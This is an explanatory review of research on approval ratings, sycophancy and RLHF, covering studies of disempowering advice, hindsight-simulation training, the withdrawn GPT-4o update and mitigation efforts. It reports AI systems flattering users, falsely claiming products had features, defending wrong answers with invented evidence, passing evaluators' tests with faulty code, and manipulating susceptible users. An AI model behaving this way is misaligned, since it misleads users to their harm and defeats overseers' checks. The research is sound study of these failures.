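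The ratings fit this account. They were low when users regretted what they had done and high when users had adopted a false belief, which seems true to the person who holds it. In a group of about 50 such cases from the ordinary conversations, the consequences included lost money, damaged relationships and legal trouble, but most users still held the false belief.

However, the researchers' definitions produced some of this contrast. They counted a delegated action as having caused harm only if the user expressed regret or something close to it, and they applied a similar rule to value judgements. People who say they are unhappy with what Claude led them to do are likely to give low ratings. For beliefs, a statement of new conviction could count as evidence, and such statements often sound like praise. One user wrote "thank you for saving the day Claude".

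The "well below average" ratings in the table exclude users who adopted Claude's value judgement or sent its message and were pleased with the result. So the study shows only that ratings are low when people regret acting, not that acting on advice lowers ratings. It also doesn't follow the same users over time, since the conversations before and after acting mostly come from different people.

The result for value judgements is the least secure. The researchers found no cases of regret about them in the 1.5 million ordinary conversations. They also couldn't find a true example on which to test the classifier, the instructions Claude followed to look for such cases.

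### The same people before and after learning the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people shop for products such as televisions with help from a chatbot. Each participant needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products had it. Participants rated their satisfaction after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

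The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two chatbots. They had trained one on ratings that simulated users gave right after a conversation, and the other on ratings that simulated users gave after seeing some of the consequences.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
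| Regret rate, based on choosing to return the purchase | 64% | 23% |
| Quality of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

A decision scored −1 if the participant bought a product without the required feature and 0 if they bought nothing. If the product had the feature, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

Buyers were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots before they knew the outcome, although one had led them to much worse decisions. That chatbot's ratings fell by more than a point once buyers learned what they had bought. The other chatbot's ratings hardly changed, so being asked twice doesn't explain the fall. Immediate ratings were related to the quality of decisions for the chatbot trained on later ratings, but not reliably for the other one.

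The shoppers' mistakes were unusually easy to recognise, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, and the researchers told buyers whether theirs did. Jones and colleagues point out that in ordinary life the results of financial or dietary advice may arrive late, a failed job application can have many causes, and some personal disputes never get a clear answer.

Without such feedback, participants in their experiments noticed some errors but couldn't tell an assistant that was wrong half the time from one that was always wrong. Participants estimated how often the assistant had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had seen the correct answers gave 3.0 to an assistant with a record of right answers, 4.6 to one that had been wrong half the time and 5.6 to one that had always been wrong. Those who hadn't seen the answers gave 3.0, 4.0 and 4.0.

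### Who leaves a rating, and what it covers

Some users who notice harm never report it. A man whose relationship ended after he sent a message Claude drafted may not reopen the conversation to rate it. If users skip the rating more often after bad personal advice than after bad code, the ratings will make conversations with disempowerment potential look better liked than they are.

Unhappy users may also disappear from the data. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) gives an example in which 60% of users are satisfied but a survey of active users finds 68%. This could happen if 12 of the 40 dissatisfied users in a group of 100 left, so that 60 of the remaining 88 were satisfied. Similarly, *Feedback by Design* (2026) reports that when a chatbot drifted away from what participants wanted during a conversation, they tended to give up instead of explaining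 the problem more precisely.

Thumbs ratings can miss harm even when users notice it, because users who want to report it may not see the thumbs as the place to do so. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily chose thumbs-up or thumbs-down for scenarios about unhelpful or irrelevant answers. When an answer seemed potentially harmful, some looked for another way to report it, especially if they thought the thumbs were only for voting.

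Each thumbs rating in Sharma and colleagues' analysis also covers a whole conversation. Someone might spend an hour improving a CV with Claude, ask in passing whether a former boss was a narcissist, and click thumbs-up because the CV is better. Neither the click nor the researchers' grade shows which part the user liked.

Users also didn't rate alternative replies, so the ratings can't show what the same user would have thought if Claude had questioned the diagnosis or handed the decision back. Cheng and colleagues made that kind of comparison in their experiments on quarrels, and people rated approving advice more highly. This makes it more plausible that Claude's users liked the validation itself, but the thumbs ratings alone don't establish it.

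### What the grading could get wrong

The automated grades contain errors. In 350 checks covering 50 conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same grade as a human 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. A one-level difference between mild and moderate matters because the comparison of ratings included only moderate and severe cases. If the errors were random, they would mostly make the difference in approval look smaller, by mixing ordinary conversations with the ones the researchers meant to study.

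But the errors may not be random, because the grading depended partly on how the user behaved. The instructions treated a user's objections as a sign that a distorted belief was less severe. The screening instructions also listed objections as a sign of healthy use and excessive gratitude as a warning sign. Users who object are probably less satisfied than users who are grateful. The grading may therefore have selected for satisfied users, which would account for some of the higher approval even if people liked disempowering replies no more than other replies.

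Even a correct grade doesn't establish harm. For example, a user who asks Claude to word a difficult message may send exactly what they wanted to say and be right to feel pleased with it.

The study also covers only one company's assistant. Sharma and colleagues expect the figures to differ for other companies' assistants, because those behave differently and attract different users. They have published their instructions so that others can repeat the analysis.

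### Do people simply want to hand over some decisions?

Sharma and colleagues worry about the high ratings because companies could train assistants on them, although a preference model they tested did not strongly favor disempowering replies. But they also suggest that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", which they don't regard as harmful in itself. People often let a doctor or a more experienced friend decide for them. Someone who is exhausted and wants to be told what to do may be satisfied because Claude did what they asked.

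Users' behaviour gives this reading some support. According to Anthropic, they asked questions like "what should I do?" and usually accepted the answers with little resistance, rather than being passive victims of manipulation.

The popularity of different subjects is weaker evidence. In months when a larger share of the rated conversations concerned mental health, a larger share of those conversations had disempowerment potential, with a correlation of 0.92. For software the correlation was −0.92. We might expect this if people were drawn to conversations with disempowerment potential, but over only 14 months, any two things that are both rising will correlate strongly, even if they are unconnected. Sharma and colleagues add that a positive correlation could appear even if users disliked these conversations in every subject, as long as they disliked them less in some subjects than in others.

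Signs of a regretted action appeared in 0.018% of the ordinary conversations, or about one for every 50 conversations with moderate or severe potential for delegated actions. This low rate doesn't settle the question, because the other 49 could include people who were glad of the help, people who never followed the advice, and people who regretted it without telling Claude.

Asking users again some weeks later would help separate these groups. Someone who knows how things turned out and would still let Claude decide probably has a lasting preference for deferring to it. Their thumbs-up would then accurately reflect what they wanted, but it wouldn't be evidence of a good decision, because people can be content to let an assistant decide even when it chooses badly.

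## How training on approval changes what assistants do

When a company trains an assistant on people's ratings, the assistant can learn the biases in those ratings. Claude's users, for example, gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs or decisions. Training can amplify such a bias because it keeps favouring whatever scores slightly higher. But developers don't train on ratings alone, and people often prefer good answers to agreeable ones.

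### From ratings to behaviour

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then usually train it on examples of good answers. The next stage is often *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF in two steps. First, people compare responses to the same request and choose the one they prefer, and developers train a *preference model* to predict these choices. Then the assistant writes many new responses, the preference model gives each one a score, called its *reward*, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely.

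Most preference models turn choices into rewards with the Bradley-Terry formula. If response A has reward r_A and response B has reward r_B, then

chance that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal rewards mean a 50% chance. A gap of about 0.4 means 60%, and a gap of about 2.2 means 90%.

Developers usually also penalise the assistant for moving too far from the *base model*, here meaning the assistant before this stage. The smaller the penalty, the more the assistant's behaviour can change to increase reward. Researchers can also see what a preference model rewards without this training by using *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes N responses and they keep the one with the highest reward.

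The choices that start this process can be unreliable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. On some trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected instead. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps, and some praised the response they had rejected. The 91% figure is not an error rate for training data, since ordinary data collection doesn't involve swaps, but it suggests that many of the choices reflect weak preferences.

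Errors in the data can also be hard to detect. When Wu reversed a random 10% of the choices in a training set, the preference model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing half of them made the model's scores useless for picking better responses, yet the scores of the selected responses still rose as the number of candidates increased.

### How a slight preference can become a strong habit

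In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out mathematically when training on approval makes an assistant more likely to agree with a false belief. Their simplest case has only two possible responses.

Suppose a man writes that he has had a cold for three days and therefore needs antibiotics. One response agrees with him, and the other explains that antibiotics don't work against cold viruses. The base model gives each response half the time, and raters prefer the agreeable one 60% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If training then finds the best balance between reward and the penalty for departing from the base model,

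odds of agreeing = 1.5^(1/β)

where β is the size of the penalty. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity.)

| Penalty (β) | Odds of agreeing | Share of responses that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 to 1 | 98% |

In every row, the same raters prefer the correction 40% of the time. With a penalty of 1, the assistant also corrects the man 40% of the time, but with a penalty of 0.1 it hardly ever does. If raters instead preferred the correction 60% of the time, a penalty of 0.1 would help him, because only 2% of responses would agree with him.

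The result also depends on how often the base model agreed before training, because training multiplies those initial odds. If it had agreed only 5% of the time, training with the same raters would raise this to 7% with a penalty of 1, and to about 75% with a penalty of 0.1. If it had never agreed, the rate would stay at zero.

Real assistants can give many responses, some of which agree more persuasively than others. Training multiplies each response's probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Agreement with a false belief grows exactly when this multiplier is higher, on average, for the base model's agreeing responses than for its correcting ones. When the penalty β is large, this is nearly the same as the agreeing responses having a higher average reward.

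When the penalty for departing from the base model is small, a few responses with very high rewards can make training increase agreement. Suppose the base model agrees half the time and all its corrections have a reward of 1. Nine in ten of its agreeing responses are clumsy, with a reward of 0, and the tenth is unusually persuasive, with a reward of 3. The average reward for agreeing is only 0.3. With a penalty of 2, training reduces agreement from 50% to 45%. With a penalty of 0.5, training raises it to 85%, nearly all of it the persuasive kind, although a developer who compared only the average rewards would expect it to fall.

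These calculations assume unlimited data and training that reaches the exact optimum, so the 98% is not a forecast for any real assistant. To test the direction of the effect, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or doubted the assistant's reply. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored the responses with publicly available preference models.

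The preference models gave corrections the higher average reward on most questions, but on roughly 30% to 40% they gave it to responses that agreed with the mistake. As the theory predicts, best-of-N selection increased agreement on those questions as N grew and reduced it on the others.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

Whether training amplifies agreement therefore depends on which responses people choose. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices.

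Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which response people chose, though not always the best. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, but even small effects can matter after training. In the antibiotics example, if raters chose the agreeable response 56% of the time instead of 60%, an assistant trained with a penalty of 0.1 would still agree 92% of the time.

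In the same study, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions a user might state and scored several replies to each with the preference model used to train Claude 2, a 2023 model. A persuasive reply that agreed with the user scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This may partly be because a bare correction isn't very helpful. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. People comparing the replies also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was hard to spot.

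More recent work suggests that people's preference for agreement is weaker and more varied than this implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to judge how strongly responses validated the user in three large sets of comparisons. The last column of the table leaves out pairs in which both responses agreed with the user equally.

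| Who made the choices | Preferred response agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred response agreed less | More agreeable response won, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crdworkers asked to imagine they had written the request (HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Users of a public site for comparing chatbots (Chatbot Arena) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| People in five countries, in a study of differing values (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

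The 59% in the first two rows is close to the 60% in the antibiotics example, but the man in that example was wrong. Many of the users in these datasets were right, and a response that agrees with a correct claim should be preferred. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

When users made mistaken claims about morality or other people, people in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable response 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment, where people leaned towards the response that agreed less.

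One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena's users judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues suggest that training on such judgements increases sycophancy, because people who hold a false belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it, while independent raters may not. They haven't tested this, and the three datasets also differ in their questions and instructions. If they are right, the problem would be worse for thumbs ratings, which also come from the person who asked.

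### Training that raised approval but not quality

Some experiments have followed the whole process, from rewards to trained models to people's judgements. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to judge whether the answers and programs were correct. Evaluators had three minutes for each story question, with the story available, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run and test.

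For the story questions, the researchers tried two preference models, one trained on Chatbot Arena's comparisons and the other on people's judgements of arguments about such stories. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of reward | Change in share of answers approved | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
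|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made people approve more answers in all three cases, but the answers were hardly more likely to be right. The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded models for correct answers instead of approval, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

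Such training also makes approval weaker evidence of quality. Suppose half of the programs are correct, and evaluators approve 70% of the correct ones both before and after training. Given the figures in the last row, about 70% of approved programs would be correct before training, but only 59% afterwards. The overall approval rate would still rise, so a developer tracking it would see an improvement.

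There are serious doubts about how far the story results apply to ordinary training. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code. During training, the model saw only the beginning of each story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The preference models never saw the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding convincing but could not check it.

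When Chandna and colleagues used the full stories and a newer model, training on general preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They re-ran only this set-up, out of three, and did not repeat the human evaluations. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance instead of falling, so the choice of model may also have mattered. About a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

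The corrected experiment shows that training on preferences can make a model more accurate, at least when the model and the preference model both have the information they need. The original experiment more closely resembles cases where nobody who gives the reward can check the answer. Many users who ask for medical or legal advice can't check the answers they get, although professional raters may have more time and better sources.

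Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models on the reactions of simulated users and found that the models could learn manipulative or deceptive ways of earning good feedback. Some behaved this way mainly towards users who were easy to influence and treated the rest normally, so an average over all users could hide the problem.

The shopping chatbots described earlier also learned from simulated users. As Liang and colleagues trained one on ratings given right after the conversation, customers' satisfaction steadily rose and the quality of their decisions fell. Eventually the average decision was worse than buying nothing. In one case, the chatbot told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two televisions had it, although neither did. The chatbot also became less truthful on general tests unrelated to shopping. Satisfaction also rose and decisions got worse when Liang and colleagues trained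 chatbots to recommend restaurants and university courses.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were then using in ChatGPT. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the more detailed of OpenAI's two accounts of what went wrong, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

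The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, more recent data, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

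Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company also gave it to a small number of users, whose ratings and behaviour suggested they liked it. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand thought it "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company gave the favourable results from users more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

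The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

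In this case, OpenAI compared two versions of an assistant by how much users liked them, chose the better-liked one and regretted it within days. This is not a clean experiment on thumbs ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and does not say how much of the shift came from the ratings. It also describes its explanation as an early assessment and does not report whether users made worse decisions with the update. The evidence that agreeable advice can affect people's decisions comes from other studies.

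OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a release even when users' responses were favourable. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It made these commitments within days of the withdrawal, so the accounts contain no evidence of how well they worked.

The first account also included a promise to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with harm that users eventually notice, but less with false beliefs they never doubt.

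### Training that didn't favour disempowering responses

Users gave higher thumbs ratings to disempowering conversations with Claude, which would be most worrying if the preference models used in training also favored disempowering responses. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model in their 2026 study of those conversations. They had Claude Opus 4.5 generate 3,600 conversations in which a user might, for example, ask the assistant to confirm a suspicion or tell them what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering response, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each, and used a standard preference model to select among them.

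The share of disempowering responses changed little when a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses was used to choose the highest-scoring of up to 32. The model did not show the strong preference for disempowerment that users' thumbs ratings might suggest.

This result is reassuring about amplification, but it also means that selecting responses with the preference model would have left most disempowering responses in place if the assistant already gave many of them. The prompts were artificial, and the AI grader sometimes gave different verdicts on responses that seemed alike. That inconsistency could hide a modest effect in either direction.

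Earlier results were also mixed. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's preference model to select responses in 2023, the assistant repeated users' mistakes less often and changed its answers less to suit users. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the assistant became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work because the user liked it. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

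Developers also reward more than approval. OpenAI says its rewards take account of whether users like an answer and whether it is correct, safe and consistent with the company's Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic has a similar document called Claude's constitution. Developers now often use such documents to generate training examples, although human feedback is still central, according to the 2026 Claude study.

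Replacing human raters with written principles doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained copies of a small model, each with an AI judge that followed the instructions for one of 20 values or for its opposite.

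The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. On average, models trained towards these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained towards the opposite values and 37.9% for those trained with neutral instructions. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions. So a badly worded principle can make an assistant slightly more sycophantic, as biased ratings can, but written principles do not generally have this effect.

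An assistant can also become more agreeable without further training. In the same study, placing a short profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. So if an assistant agrees too much after a company adds a memory feature, the ratings used to train it may not be the cause.

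### Rating advice after the outcome

One remedy is to ask for ratings later. A customer who rates a chatbot's advice on buying a television as the conversation ends has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess by exaggerating. Once she has the television at home, the chatbot's claims about its resolution affect her rating much less.

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and it would mean letting some people act on bad advice. Liang and colleagues instead use a language model to simulate what the user decides and what happens next, a method they call *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS). The rater sees this simulated outcome before choosing between two conversations. The simulation must not rely on the assistant's claims, or a false claim about a television could make the simulated purchase turn out well. If it doesn't rely on them,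 the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating, even when the simulation contains mistakes.

With this method, simulated customers' satisfaction and the quality of their decisions rose together during training. The chatbot learned to say when no product met the customer's needs. The researchers found the same benefit when they trained chatbots to recommend restaurants and courses, and the shopping chatbot did better on general tests of truthfulness. The trial with real shoppers, described earlier, also favoured the chatbot trained this way.

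This is unusually good evidence for a remedy because it includes real people's decisions, although they were shopping in an experiment. But the simulation had a table of every product's features and prices, and no such table exists for whether a woman should leave her job or forgive her brother. A language model could generate a plausible outcome for either, but if bold decisions usually worked out in its predictions, training would teach the assistant to recommend them. For such decisions, developers might have to follow up with real users, perhaps a small sample who agree to take part.

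### Correcting the reward

Developers could also keep the ratings and remove the part of the reward that comes from agreeing with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing such agreement. In the antibiotics example, this correction would subtract ln 1.5 from the reward of the agreeable response. The two responses would then have equal rewards, and the assistant would keep agreeing with the man half the time, whatever the penalty for departing from the base model.

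An assistant that agrees with false claims half the time still does so far too often. The correction is meant only to stop training from making the problem worse, and a developer who wanted fewer false agreements would have to subtract more. The correction also requires a way to recognise when a response agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. Agreement can be subtle, as when a response accepts a false assumption without comment, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

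Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, but they cite an earlier paper by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Nobody has shown whether the smallest correction keeps more of training's other benefits than a cruder one would.

A simpler correction partly worked on Claude 2's preference model. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers, and the assistant's agreement, to the start of each conversation that the preference model scored. It then selected less sycophantic responses, but it was still much worse than an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. They also had the preference model, without the added request, pick the best of 4,096 responses from a model told to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the responses it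 picked were sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those the ideal judge picked. The ideal judge still picked some sycophantic responses because the model sometimes hadn't written a truthful one.

### Training on the situations where an assistant gives in

Anthropic has tried to reduce sycophancy, starting by finding where it occurs. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an AI grader to examine about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Users pushed back against Claude more often in relationship conversations than in others (21% compared with 15%). Across all topics, Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back (18% compared with 9%).

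The researchers then created artificial conversations about relationships that copied the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. During training, Claude wrote two responses to each situation, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution, without considering anyone's satisfaction.

Anthropic tested the resulting models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. This is a demanding test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it seems to have said already. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as the previous version, Opus 4.6. It also improved on other topics, although the new training conversations covered only relationships.

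Anthropic doesn't claim that the new data caused the improvement, since many other things changed between the two versions and it did not train a version without the data. The method of selecting conversations may also have favoured the newer model. If Opus 4.6 had been sycophantic in some of the original conversations, the test would have included known failures of Opus 4.6 but not of Opus 4.7. A copy of Claude did the grading and may have shared some of the faults it was looking for.

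Less sycophancy also doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. A woman who asks whether her partner is manipulating her may get a more balanced answer from the newer model, but the transcript doesn't show what she does afterwards or whether it is wise. To find out, Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance from Claude.
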